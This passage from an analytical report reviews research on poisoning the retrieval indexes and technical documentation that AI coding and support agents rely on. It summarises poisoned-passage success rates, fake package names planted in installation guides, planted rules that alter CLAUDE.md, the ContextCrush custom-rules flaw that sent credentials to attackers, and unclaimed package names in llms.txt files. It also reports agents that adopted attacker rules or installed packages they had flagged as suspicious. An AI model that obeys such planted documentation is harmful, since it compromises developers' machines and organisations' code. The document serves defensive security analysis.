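The position of the prefix can also matter. When a prefix tuned for the start of a text was moved 20 tokens in, its success rate against OpenAI's model fell from 80% to nearly zero, but it stayed above 50% against most other models. Someone who edits an existing page has little control over where the prefix falls in a chunk, because the operator's software sets where each chunk begins.

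### When the page is already about the question

The finding that unoptimised text never gets retrieved may not hold for planted text that is on the same topic as the question. Attack texts like the one that Chang and colleagues planted score as low as about −0.1 against a question before the prefix is added, because they are about something else. A sentence on the vendor's refund page saying that refunds take sixty days resembles a question about refunds even without a prefix.

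One of their smaller tests supports the same conclusion. They replaced the command with a false answer to the question and tested this on Natural Questions with Llama 2. Copying the whole question in front of the false answer gave 58% success, and two optimised tokens did just as well. A single token gave 50%.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a false edit in a manual. They planted one document per question, written as news of a change. Each document states the old answer, invents events that made it out of date, and lists supposed authorities that now accept the new answer. They didn't copy the question into the document or tune it against any retrieval system. With 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, the documents misled four small open models on 61% to 91% of questions.

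The higher figures should be discounted heavily because the indexes were so small. For Natural Questions, the index held 100 planted documents and only 115 to 127 legitimate passages, compared with 2.7 million in the full benchmark. Planted documents thus made up nearly half of the index and filled 47% of the top five results on average, about what a random draw would give. HotpotQA, another question-answering benchmark, had the same problem, with 200 legitimate passages.

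The MS MARCO run is more informative because its index held 9,139 legitimate passages. Lu and colleagues tested earlier attacks in the same way, with one document per question. One of these attacks, from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), supports a false answer with a chain of invented evidence.

| Planted document | Questions with a planted document in the top five | Success across four models |
|---|---|---|
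| Copies the question and asserts the false answer (*PoisonedRAG*) | 88% | 34–43% |
| Calls the correct answer outdated | 83% | 58–62% |
| Cites invented evidence (*One Shot Dominance*) | 77% | 53–61% |
| Tells a story of change (Lu and colleagues) | 66% | 61–63% |

The retrieval column counts any planted document, including one written for a different question, so it may overstate how often the right one was retrieved. In the last row, ordinary prose about the subject, not optimized for search, reached the top five for up to two thirds of questions, and the models then gave the false answer nearly every time. Copying the question into the document improved retrieval, but the models gave the false answer less than half the time when only a bare assertion followed it. Each result comes from a single run on a separately drawn sample of questions, so the small gaps between the lower three rows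 may be due to chance.

Zhurekbay and colleagues ran a similar comparison in August 2026 with eight models, including some much stronger ones. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. Their own passage, which names the correct answer and denies it, succeeded on 86% to 94% of questions with Mistral 7B, a small open model, and on 31% to 44% with GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model they tested.

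Planted passages that called the correct answer outdated fooled GPT-5.5 on 69% to 91% of questions. GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer 91% to 99% of the time when the passage used a direct, instruction-style injection. A developer who tested only one kind of planted passage could easily conclude that a vulnerable model was robust.

They also tested which parts of their passage made it effective. Removing the denial lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points on average. Removing the question's key terms lowered it by about ten points, which they attribute mainly to poorer retrieval and a weaker match with the topic. But their planted document always began with a copy of the target question, so these success rates apply to an attacker who knows what the user will ask.

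### Whether chunking breaks the attack

Retrieval systems split a real page into chunks before searching it. Suppose an attacker adds a paragraph addressed to AI agents at the bottom of a vendor's long refund page. Although the page is about refunds, its last chunk may contain only the planted paragraph, and that chunk then has to rank in the top k on its own score.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a planted document's score survives the cutting. They divided the score of its best chunk by the score of the whole document:

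$$\text{retention} = \frac{\max_{c}\ \mathrm{sim}(q,c)}{\mathrm{sim}(q,D)}$$

Retention is the share of a planted document's whole-document score that remains after the document is split into chunks. For three earlier attacks, including *PoisonedRAG*, median retention was roughly 0.7 with 512-character chunks and 0.30 to 0.34 with 128-character chunks. A document that scored 0.8 whole would score about 0.26 at the smaller chunk size.

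They then added a reranker, a second model that processes the question together with each retrieved chunk and reorders the chunks. Many production systems use one. Rerankers tend to rank passages that answer the question directly higher, so a text that matches the question only in overall vocabulary drops down the list. The earlier attacks succeeded on 84% to 96% of questions without chunking and reranking, but on only 12% to 37% with both.

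Nie and colleagues showed that an attacker can adapt by writing documents in which every part stands on its own, mentioning the question's subject and giving the false answer. They tuned these documents for different chunk sizes and against a reranker similar to the victim's. Success went back up to between 89% and 96%. In a separate test with 128-character chunks, success stayed at 80% or more when the system embedded each chunk separately, and above 70% when it embedded the whole document before cutting it into chunks.

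There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The largest chunks tested were 512 characters, or about 85 words, which is shorter than the 100-word passages that Zhurekbay and colleagues consider ordinary. Longer chunks would presumably break up fewer attacks. In the main setting, the attacker also had an open model from the same family as the victim's reranker. The paper's text describes the reranker as the most important part of the tuning, but its table shows a larger loss from dropping the term that keeps each chunk coherent.

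None of these experiments tested an edited manual page, but their results suggest that whether planted text survives chunking and reranking depends on what the attacker changes. If someone replaces "ten" with "sixty" in the sentence that states the refund period, no sensible splitter will separate the false claim from the relevant words, because they are in the same sentence. A reranker should also score that sentence highly because it answers the question directly. A command about something else is easier to cut off, unless the attacker places it right beside the refund period or words it as part of the answer. Chunking and reranking should therefore give some protection against planted commands but very little against false statements.

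### How much of the question the attacker needs

An attacker who plants a page about refunds won't know the exact words customers will use to ask about them. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the question the attacker knew. They used 623 questions from two BEIR corpora, SciFact (scientific claims) and NFCorpus, and planted one, three or five documents per question. They tested only retrieval, and counted an attack as successful when a document planted for the question reached the top ten.

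Most of their tests combined keyword search with an older method of comparing meanings. A single planted document containing the full question reached the top ten for every SciFact question and 89% of NFCorpus questions. Planting five raised the NFCorpus figure only to 91%, but the extra copies pushed out legitimate documents. On SciFact, at least one relevant document was in the top ten for 66% of questions before the attack, 65% with one planted document, and 55% with five.

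The test of an attacker who knows only some of a question's words used 162 long SciFact questions, with five planted documents for each. Knowing two randomly chosen words, about a fifth of the question's useful words, was enough to get planted documents retrieved for 39.5% of questions. Knowing four was enough for 89.5%. The NFCorpus questions are too short for this test because two words often make up the whole question. An attacker who wants to reach people asking about late card refunds could probably guess four of the words they will use.

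Sung and colleagues also tested BGE-small, a modern embedding model, using five planted documents that copied the full question. Planted text reached the top ten results for every question in both corpora, and appending standard injection commands barely changed this. Copying the question worked better here than it did for Chang and colleagues, who planted one document and counted only the top five results. Sung and colleagues did not repeat the partial-knowledge test with BGE-small, so the 39.5% and 89.5% figures apply only to the older methods.

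### From benchmark corpora to a bank's index

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the planted text straight into the index. This sets both a and s to one in the bank's formula, so the success rates don't account for the crawler or the extraction software. None of the corpora is a vendor manual, and experiments with poisoned software manuals mostly test what an agent does once it has the page.

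The benchmarks also count only the questions that the attacker chose, while the bank's r is an average over everything customers ask. If one question in 200 is about refund times, and the system retrieves the planted passage for 90% of those, r is 0.0045. A paper would report that attack as 90% successful, even though r is far below the 0.1 in the earlier example. A planted passage could raise r by matching many different questions, but most of these experiments tailor each document to one question.

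Deployed systems differ from the test systems, mostly in ways that make attacks harder. Many rewrite a question before searching. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks became weaker in conversations of several turns, because the system rewrites each new question using the earlier ones. Chang and colleagues did not test reranking or combined keyword and embedding search, and they acknowledge that either might reduce their success rates. They tried three simple filters, all of which failed once they adapted the attack.

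How much competition a planted page will face is harder to predict. A vendor's manual may repeat its refund terms on six pages, which would crowd out a planted page, or it may describe an error code only once. None of these papers measures this for real documentation, but an operator can do so with an ordinary search log by recording, for each common question, the score of the lowest-ranked chunk that reaches the model. A planted page would face the least competition on questions where that score is unusually low.

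## Experiments on what agents do with poisoned technical documentation

Once a planted page reaches the model, the outcome depends on f, the chance that the model repeats or obeys it, and e, the chance that doing so has an effect. A support assistant's answer has an effect only if a customer believes it. A coding agent can cause the effect by itself because it edits files and runs commands.

### When following the page is the task

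Suppose a programmer at the bank asks a coding agent to connect the bank's app to the vendor's payments library, and someone has altered the vendor's installation guide. The original listed one package, `examplepay`. The altered guide lists two:

```
pip install examplepay examplepay-verify
```

The `pip` program installs Python packages by name from PyPI, a public registry where anyone can upload a package under an unused name. The attacker, not the vendor, made up the name `examplepay-verify` and registered it there. The package's code can run on the programmer's machine during installation, with the programmer's permissions.

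Nothing about the second package looks out of place, because many real libraries need a companion package and the agent is reading the guide to find out which ones. A model might notice an odd instruction on a refund page, such as one to email somebody a file, but installation guides consist largely of instructions to download and run other people's code.

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the Trusted Executor Dilemma. They took 500 real README files, the introductory documents of software projects, and added instructions to send private files to an attacker. The commercial agent they tested did so in up to 85% of trials, with consistent results across five programming languages and three positions in the file. None of the 15 participants in a user study detected the planted instructions, although with so small a sample the true detection rate could be nearly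 one in five.

A harmless page can still lead an agent to malicious code. In one task from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the user asks the agent to follow a project's README and install what it needs. The README leads to a setup script, which installs the real dependencies along with a back door disguised as a health monitor. The attack succeeds if the agent runs the script without reading it, as many programmers would.

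An attacker can also poison documentation without writing instructions to the agent. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes attacks that hide malicious code in code examples and configuration templates, which agents tend to copy because they treat documentation as authoritative. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites that paper's finding that, under strong defences, explicit malicious instructions never succeeded, but the same payload hidden in documentation succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time.

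### Getting a false package name into generated code

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, tested whether poisoned code manuals could make a model recommend an attacker's package. They assumed the attacker wouldn't know what programmers would ask but would have a collection of similar questions. They tuned the attack on 80% of their questions and tested it on the remaining 20%.

Each poisoned document had two additions. The first, a ranking sequence, was a string of up to 20 tokens, usually gibberish, at the end of a line of code. Like Chang and colleagues' prefix, it made the document more similar to the expected questions. The second, an inducing sequence, was a comment beside the line that loads the real package. It recommended the attacker's package, for example `matplotlib_safe` in place of the charting library `matplotlib`.

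Several language models wrote candidate comments, most of them promising better security or stability, and the researchers translated these into eight languages. They then chose the comment s that made the attacker's package name most probable in a small open model:

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(l_t \mid c, s, l_{<t})$$

Here l₁ to lₙ are the tokens of the package name and c is the surrounding code. If a name has three tokens and a comment gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the comment scores 0.36.

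An attack counted as successful if the generated code imported the attacker's package. Ye and colleagues report success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as the charting tools matplotlib and seaborn, but only a few combinations of package and model reached that level. `matplotlib_safe` succeeded on 68% of questions with GPT-4o-mini, 10% with GPT-4o and 3% with GPT-4 Turbo. For seaborn, only `malware_seaborn` passed 50%, reaching 53% (apparently eight of 15 questions) with two of the six target models.

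They tried 21 package names in three programming languages, giving 126 combinations of name and target model. Only 12 combinations succeeded on more than 50% of questions, and nine of those were in Rust. The highest rate in JavaScript was 16%. Misspelt names succeeded less often than names with a reassuring suffix, probably because models tend to correct typing errors. `requstss`, a real malicious package that imitated the popular `requests`, succeeded with one model, on 12.5% of questions.

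Ye and colleagues also highlight that the attack can work when only 0.01% of the database is poisoned. They measured this for matplotlib with DeepSeek-V3, where that 0.01% amounted to 3% of the documents that mention matplotlib. In their main matplotlib test, they poisoned 0.15% of the database, and on average seven of the ten retrieved passages were poisoned. A stranger would struggle to poison that much of a famous library's public documentation. It would be much easier with a small vendor's library, where one manual may be most of the available documentation.

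The attack's success rate with GPT-4o-mini also fell when the victim used an embedding model that the attacker hadn't tuned for. It fell for all three packages tested, sometimes to zero. But an attacker may not need tuning, since an ordinary comment recommending `matplotlib_safe` on security grounds, with no ranking sequence, succeeded on 19% of questions.

All the target models date from 2025 or earlier, and the measurements cover only the generated code. Ye and colleagues also got GitHub Copilot to suggest a malicious dependency from an altered reference document, but they don't report a success rate for coding agents.

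### What a poisoned guide leaves in a project

Context Hub is an open-source documentation service for coding agents, introduced by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. In March 2026, the developer Mickey Shmueli tested what agents would do with a poisoned Context Hub document and published the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*.

Shmueli wrote two poisoned guides, one for Stripe Checkout, a widely used payment service, and one for Plaid Link, a less common one that connects apps to bank accounts. The installation commands and code examples in each guide used a package that didn't exist, `stripe-checkout-guard` or `plaid-link-verify`. Each guide also included an instruction for the agent to add a rule to `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads when it works on the project. The Stripe rule required the fake package on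 all payment endpoints, supposedly to comply with the card industry's security standard.

He ran Claude Code with three models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest) at four effort levels, which control how much a model reasons. He ran each combination of model, effort level and guide ten times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run used an isolated container with a freshly reset project folder, and a script then searched the files for the fake package's name. Each figure in the table is out of 40 runs.

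| Model | Guide | Fake package in dependency file and code | `CLAUDE.md` altered | Warning in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Plaid | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Haiku | Stripe | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Plaid | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| Sonnet | Stripe | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| Opus | Plaid | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Opus | Stripe | 0 | 15 | 9 |

Haiku wrote the fake package into the project in all 80 runs, at every effort level, and never gave a warning. More effort seemed to help Sonnet, which wrote the package in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower levels and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. Opus never wrote it in 80 runs, which counts against the strongest reading of Kao and colleagues' dilemma, in which agents cannot tell a malicious step from a legitimate one.

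But Opus altered `CLAUDE.md` in 15 of the 40 Stripe runs, listing the fake package as a project dependency without installing it. Higher effort didn't prevent this. It happened once in ten runs at the lowest effort level and four to six times at each higher level, a difference that could be due to chance.

The altered file can do harm long after the first session. The programmer will probably commit it to the project's shared repository along with the working code. A week later, a colleague asks another agent to change the payment page. That agent never sees the poisoned guide, but it finds the attacker's rule in a file where the bank's own programmers keep their instructions. The rule stays there even if someone corrects the original guide.

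Shmueli describes this spread as proven, but his runs show only that the agent edits the file. He reset the folder each time, so no second agent read the altered rule. The attack probably would have spread at least sometimes. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes a similar attack through skills, which are files that give an agent instructions for a type of task. A malicious skill steers the agent towards the attacker's packages during ordinary programming. Attackers have also begun to plant instruction files directly. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports one, found in a Downloads folder, that was written to get OpenAI's Codex agent to install a malicious package.

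The warnings offered less protection than one might expect from their number. With each guide, Sonnet warned in 19 of 40 runs and altered `CLAUDE.md` in 23, so at least two runs must have included both. Shmueli also found sessions in which Sonnet called the package suspicious and still wrote it into the dependency file. A warning in the chat helps only if someone reads it, and a colleague who later installs everything in the dependency file won't see it.

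### The test conditions and the review record

Shmueli's system prompt told the agent to look up documentation before writing code and to follow its setup steps. All 240 runs used that prompt, so they can't show how much of the effect came from it. An agent with a more cautious prompt might resist poisoned documentation better.

The prompt is plausible, though. Snyk's *context-hub* (2026), a security audit of a published skill for using the service, warns that the skill tells agents to write code strictly from the documents they fetch. A programmer who installs a documentation service presumably wants the agent to rely on it.

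The poisoned guides came from a local disk, through the same software that normally serves Context Hub's documents. This made the agent's side realistic but didn't test whether the guides could have got into the public collection. In the bank's formula, a, s and r were all one. The packages named in the guides didn't exist, so no run could execute an attacker's code. A real attacker would register the names, and an agent that checked only whether a package existed would then find it.

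Forty runs with one guide are also less informative than runs with forty different guides. If Opus's true rate of writing the package from these two guides were 4%, 80 clean runs in a row would be unlikely, but the rate might be higher with a differently worded guide. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's error rate roughly doubled with a different kind of planted passage. The two guides also differ in structure, so Shmueli does not treat the comparison between Plaid and Stripe as controlled. The write-up does not give the version numbers of the three models.

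Shmueli discloses that he develops LAP, a competing product that builds its documentation from official specifications and accepts no community contributions. This matters little for the counts, which came from exact text matching, but it is a reason for more caution about his account of how Context Hub handles contributions.

Anyone can contribute to Context Hub. According to its contribution guide, a contributor writes a document with a short header, runs a program that validates the build, and submits a pull request. The header includes a field for the document's source, which the contributor fills in. The guide calls for clear structure and practical code examples, but it mentions no security review and no check that the packages in a document are genuine.

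Shmueli reports that maintainers often merged documentation within hours, and that some core team members merged their own changes almost immediately. Three proposed security fixes, including one to verify the integrity of content, had received no reviews. The project had assigned a detailed vulnerability report from 12 March to a team member, who hadn't publicly acknowledged it. Shmueli didn't submit a poisoned guide, so the quick merging doesn't prove that a maintainer would accept one.

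He also criticizes the project for having no `SECURITY.md`, the file that tells people how to report vulnerabilities. But Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub*, an entry in an index of open-source projects, lists that file in a copy of the project's details from 20 March, the first day of his audit. He may have checked before the maintainers added it, or missed it.

Context Hub had not fixed the problem when the audit ended on 23 March, and it is unclear whether its maintainers have since added a check. Context7 had fixed a related flaw in February.

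### Newer models and a neutral request

In July 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, in nine combinations of model and harness, the software that runs a model's commands and controls its permissions. They asked each agent to read a project's files, install its dependencies and check that the main module loaded, but did not tell it to obey the documentation. The agents actually installed packages, and an attack counted as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installation.

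The agents corrected obvious misspellings of package names, such as `tranformers` for `transformers`, in essentially every run. They missed plausible alternative spellings, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`, more often, at rates that depended on both the model and the harness.

The agents were much worse at spotting bad package sources. In these attacks, the package name is correct, but the documentation adds an option that makes `pip` look for it on the attacker's server as well as on PyPI. Nearly every combination of model and harness installed the package. The option has legitimate uses and appears in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub, so it looks as ordinary as the companion package in the bank's example. Someone who altered the vendor's guide could keep the name `examplepay` and change only where the agent gets the package.

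Bagmar and Saraf found that changing only the harness made a surprisingly large difference to how often the same model caught the attack. When the untrusted server appeared to be on the programmer's own machine, the model caught the attack in 10 of 10 runs with the first harness and 9 of 30 with the second. With an external server, it caught the attack in 0 of 10 runs with the first harness and 10 of 10 with the second. Neither harness was safer in both cases, and a company can't assume that a model will be as careful in the company's tools as it was in somebody else's test.

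Bagmar and Saraf repeated eight of their tests ten times with each of the nine combinations. In 56 of the 72 resulting sets, all ten runs had the same outcome. An altered guide that fools the bank's agent once will therefore probably fool it again, contrary to the bank's formula, which assumes that outcomes are independent.

Most of the bad names in these tests imitated a real package, which gives a model something to compare them with. Shmueli's `stripe-checkout-guard` isn't a misspelling of anything, so the strong results on names don't show that newer models would reject an invented companion package.

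### Claims the agent cannot check

Park and colleagues' experiments with AI security agents suggest why an agent might reject one false statement and accept another. These agents use retrieved write-ups to look for exploitable flaws in software. The tests covered 11 practice challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities, and the agent searched a collection of 8,651 documents.

Some false write-ups convinced the agent that a real flaw was harmless. Others led it to look for a flaw that didn't exist, or named the right flaw but gave a method that wouldn't work. A bank that used such an agent to examine the vendor's software could receive a report that misses a dangerous flaw.

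Park and colleagues sort false claims into three levels, according to what the agent could use to refute them:

$$L(c;S,K)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ can settle } c\\ 2 & \text{if } S \text{ cannot, but } K \text{ can}\\ 3 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In this formula, c is the claim, S is the material available to the agent (such as source code), and K is what the model learned in training. A claim about the bank's own code is at level 1 if the agent has that code. A claim about a well-known library may be at level 2. A claim about how a vendor's server behaves this week is probably at level 3.

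The agents almost always rejected claims at level 1 and almost always adopted claims at level 3. At level 2, the result depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three famous vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in widely used logging software. It accepted false claims about seven vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended. An earlier Claude model had accepted another false claim, about the database software Redis, but Opus 4.6 rejected it and cited specific knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts.

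The classification explains these results less well than it seems to. Park and colleagues assigned levels to the real vulnerabilities partly based on which claims the model adopted, so the finding that it adopts every level 3 claim is close to true by definition. In the cases they chose, all seven accepted claims also concerned both recent vulnerabilities and behaviour that the agent couldn't observe, which makes it hard to tell which of the two led the model to accept them.

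When there was no correct write-up alongside the false one, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each adopted the false claim in all nine challenges they attempted, and Claude did so in all five it attempted. The researchers had supplied the write-ups directly. This set-up mattered, because these challenges included the one whose false claim the agent rejected in the full system.

Telling the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it couldn't reduced adoption from 100% to about zero in five challenges. That worked because the agent could fall back on source code. Retrieving several documents also helped, but only where a correct one existed. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt, for instance by publishing several false write-ups that agree.

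The three levels fit Bagmar and Saraf's results fairly well. Training teaches a model the correct spelling of a popular package but not who runs an unfamiliar server. The levels fit Shmueli's results less well. Opus's training data should cover Stripe better than Plaid, yet Opus warned about the fake Stripe package in 9 of 40 runs and the fake Plaid package in 30. Shmueli suggests that an extra package seems more plausible for Stripe because Stripe already has so many real ones.

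None of these experiments includes a model released after July 2026. The change from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 suggests that newer models will reject more of the claims that contradict what they learned in training. But a model can't know from training whether a vendor published a companion package this morning, so the agent would have to check the vendor's site or ask the programmer. Park and colleagues' agents had tools, but none tried the extra checks that a level 3 claim would need, such as finding out exactly which version of a component was running.

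## Tests on live documentation services and real organisations

In the experiments above, the researchers supplied the poisoned document themselves, so they couldn't show whether such text would get through a working service to somebody else's agent. In 2026, two groups of security researchers worked outside the laboratory. Noma Labs found a way to send malicious instructions through Context7, a documentation service that many coding agents consult. Alon Hertz and his colleagues relied on mistakes that software vendors had already published, rather than planting any text.

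### Commands from a read-only service

MCPProxy's *ContextCrush, DockerDash, and the Death of Trusted MCP Servers* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, reports that Context7 has over 50,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub and more than 8 million downloads of the software that connects it to agents. Noma's attack, which became known as ContextCrush, did not require breaking into Context7 or any vendor.

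Outsiders can add projects to Context7, so an attacker can list a library of their own and become its maintainer. Maintainers get a feature called Custom Rules, which is meant for giving AI assistants advice about the library, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. For example, a payments vendor might use it to tell agents to use the current refund function instead of the one it replaced. Context7 delivered whatever the maintainer wrote there to agents without filtering it.

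The attacker still needs an agent to pick the planted library, and the loose name that the agent looks up may match several projects. Noma's researchers could inflate the popularity signals that the service used, which would make a new project look established. Once the agent picks the library, the rules apparently come with its documentation, whatever the programmer asked about it, so the attacker doesn't have to outrank legitimate chunks for each question, as Chang and colleagues did.

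The last step takes place on the programmer's machine and requires nothing from the programmer beyond a routine question about a library. The agent that receives Context7's text can often write files and open a command line. Both of Context7's own tools are read-only and can do neither, which MCPProxy notes makes the server safe by traditional measures. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), the entry for this flaw in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes instructions that make the agent collect credentials from environment files, where programmers keep the passwords and keys for software they are building. The instructions then make the agent send the credentials to a service that the attacker controls and delete files.

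Upstash, the company that runs Context7, fixed the flaw in February 2026, and public accounts of it appeared in March. There is no known case of anyone exploiting it, but an attack could have gone unnoticed because a malicious rule would have reached the agent as part of an ordinary documentation response, and few companies keep those responses.

The case shows that a popular service contained every step needed to get from a stranger's account to a programmer's files. How often a model would obey the planted rule is unknown, because the vulnerability record includes no success rate or model name, and Shmueli's runs with Context Hub show how much the choice of model can matter. A rule that tells an agent to send away passwords is also far easier to notice than an extra package. An attacker targeting a careful model would probably use the rules field to recommend a companion library instead.

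### A medium score for a flaw that empties other people's machines

The flaw entered the national database on 18 August 2026, about six months after the repair. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* credits Eli Ainhorn of Noma with the discovery. It rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 6.4 out of 10, although Infosecurity Magazine had called it critical.

The details of the score explain most of the disagreement. VulnCheck judged that the attack works over the network, needs only an ordinary account and no unusual conditions, and only requires the victim to work as usual. It rated the harm to Context7 itself as none, and the harm to other systems as high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The scoring standard, CVSS 4.0, gives less weight to harm in connected systems than to harm in the vulnerable product, so the total stays in the medium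 range.

Poisoned documentation nearly always does its damage on somebody else's computer, so such flaws will tend to get middling severity scores. A bank that acts only on high and critical entries would have missed this one. The record also lists the affected software as Context7 "through 2.1.2", but the maintainers' rules come from Upstash's service. Checking which version a programmer has installed may therefore reveal little about whether that programmer's agent ever received a malicious rule.

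Having one operator in the middle also allows problems to be fixed centrally. Upstash probably made the repair on its own servers, which would have protected every connected agent at once, with no action from the programmers. Nobody can make such a central repair to text that vendors publish on their own sites.

### How many sites publish llms.txt, and what writes the files

The llms.txt convention looks like the opposite arrangement, with each company responsible for its own file. Estimates of how many sites have adopted it range from almost none to a third. The best account of why comes from Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). Common Crawl, which archives a large part of the public web, requested the file from about 4.9 million addresses. A successful response came back from 22.3% of them, but only 52.5% of those responses contained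 text:

$$0.223 \times 0.525 \approx 0.117$$

Many of the other successful responses were ordinary web pages, because some sites return their home page for any unknown address. Others were copies of robots.txt, an older file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Counting every successful response would have nearly doubled the apparent number of adopters.

Common Crawl also cites counts by Sistrix and Ahrefs, two companies that sell search-marketing software, and by the Web Almanac, a regular survey of how websites are built. The table also includes the hosting companies that webhosting.today checked and the security companies that rud.is checked.

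| Count | Sites examined | Share with an llms.txt file |
|---|---|---|
| Sistrix | All websites | Under 0.005% |
| Web Almanac, 2025 | Its own sample of the web | About 2% |
| Common Crawl, July 2026 | Random sample of hosts it can fetch | 11.7% |
| webhosting.today, June 2026 | 736 hosting and infrastructure companies | 15% |
| Ahrefs | 137,210 domains | 28%, as an upper bound |
| rud.is, September 2026 | 100 cybersecurity companies | 34% |

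The lower rows matter most for the bank, because a payment vendor with an API is more like a security company than the average website.

Most of these files are generated from templates rather than written by the company whose name is on them. Common Crawl found that templates produced 68% of its 584,107 files, and that a single website builder, Wix, accounted for 241,448 (41%). Nearly 45% of the files mention the Model Context Protocol, almost entirely because Wix inserts a line directing agents to a service they can call. Whoever controls that template can change where about 240,000 sites send agents, so the risk is concentrated here too, though less visibly than at Context7.

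Wix mainly serves small businesses, and few coding agents will install software because a small business's website recommends it. GitBook and Mintlify, which host software manuals, account for far fewer files than Wix in the same collection, with 2,498 and 169 respectively. An error or a malicious line in one of those files would matter more, because programmers go to such sites for commands to run.

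Site owners don't seem to check these files closely. About 1.4% of the files that Common Crawl examined, or roughly 8,400, contain traces of a chatbot conversation, most often an unfilled placeholder such as "[Insert company name]", so at least several thousand site owners published a file without reading it through. rud.is found that the file of A10 Networks, a security company, directed agents to a password-protected test copy of its website. webhosting.today states that none of the 110 hosting companies with a file had any control that would detect a change to it. That claim is probably too strong, because an outside auditor can see that a file has no signature but not whether a company monitors its own server.

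### Registering the names that vendors got wrong

Hertz and his colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli startup, collected 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files (the latter contain the full text of a site's documentation) from 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They then checked whether the software packages and web domains in those files existed. According to Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), 120 files, each on a different site, pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain.

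Suppose the payment vendor's llms.txt contains this line:

```
pip install examplepay-helper
```

The vendor had planned to release a package under that name but released it under another. While the name is unregistered, the command fails, and the agent reports an error or looks for another way. Once an outsider registers the name, the command works, so users see no error to report to the vendor.

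TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and documentation invented by a language model as causes of wrong names. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, the unclaimed packages belonged to six public registries for different programming languages. The unclaimed domains included expired registrations and abandoned addresses on hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify, which anyone could claim for free.

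A dead domain can be as dangerous as a dead package name. Many installation guides tell the reader to download a script and pass it straight to the shell, as in `curl https://example.dev | sh`. Whoever owns the domain controls the script and can send different scripts to different visitors.

The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages under them that did nothing except contact the researchers' server when they ran. Within an hour they had a response from a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more came later, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups.

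Each package also recorded the program that started it, the program that started that one, and so on up the chain of parent processes. This chain leads back to a terminal window if a programmer types the command by hand, but includes the agent's own program if a coding agent issues it. The researchers used these records to identify Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent. None of the three companies had responded to questions when the findings were first reported.

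Nobody had planted an instruction in any of these files. In an interview that a reader quotes beneath Schneier's post, Hertz distinguishes this problem from prompt injection, in which somebody plants a malicious command. Here the command can be harmless and come from the real vendor, and the danger arises later, when someone else claims the name it refers to. His team's clearest example involved Clerk, which sells sign-in software. Clerk's own file contained a command that looked like any other installation step, but the package name was missing from the registry.

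This defeats several checks that would catch an edited page. If the bank compares tonight's copy of the vendor's documentation with last night's, it will find no difference. A digital signature on the file would be valid, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands would find an ordinary installation step. Only checking the package name would help. Before the registration, that check would show that the package doesn't exist, but after it, someone would have to notice that the package is a few days old and belongs to a stranger.

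The agent is unlikely to notice either. As with Shmueli's invented packages, it has no well-known name to compare this one with, and it has good reason to trust a vendor on the names of the vendor's own products. "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth," Hertz told his interviewer, adding that the people supervising them do the same.

### Two sets of figures

Published accounts of the experiment disagree on the number of files. Tom's Hardware gives 8,565, while Schneier and TechRadar give 8,265. One total is presumably a typing error. The agreement between Schneier and TechRadar is weak evidence for 8,265, because TechRadar drew on a report in the technology magazine Ars Technica, and the passage in Schneier's post may well come from the same report.

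Other differences are easier to reconcile. Tom's Hardware counts 237 faulty references, which could be about two in each of the 120 files, although its count also seems to include packages that had moved or no longer matched the current documentation. It reports a first response after four minutes rather than within an hour, but the first machine to respond may not have belonged to a Fortune 500 company.

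The figure of 6,214 domains is more puzzling. A site normally has at most one llms.txt and one llms-full.txt, so 8,265 files would require at least 4,133 sites, or two thirds of the domains. That is about double the share that rud.is found among security companies. Either the researchers counted only domains where they had already found a file, or some domains had files at several addresses. The 120 faulty files amount to about 2% of the domains, but that may be 2% of large companies with an llms.txt file rather than 2% of all large companies.

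### How many agents read the files and installed nothing

The biggest gap concerns the agents that never contacted the researchers' server. In the terms of the bank's formula, the researchers observed roughly

$$\text{installs} \approx N \cdot r \cdot f \cdot e$$
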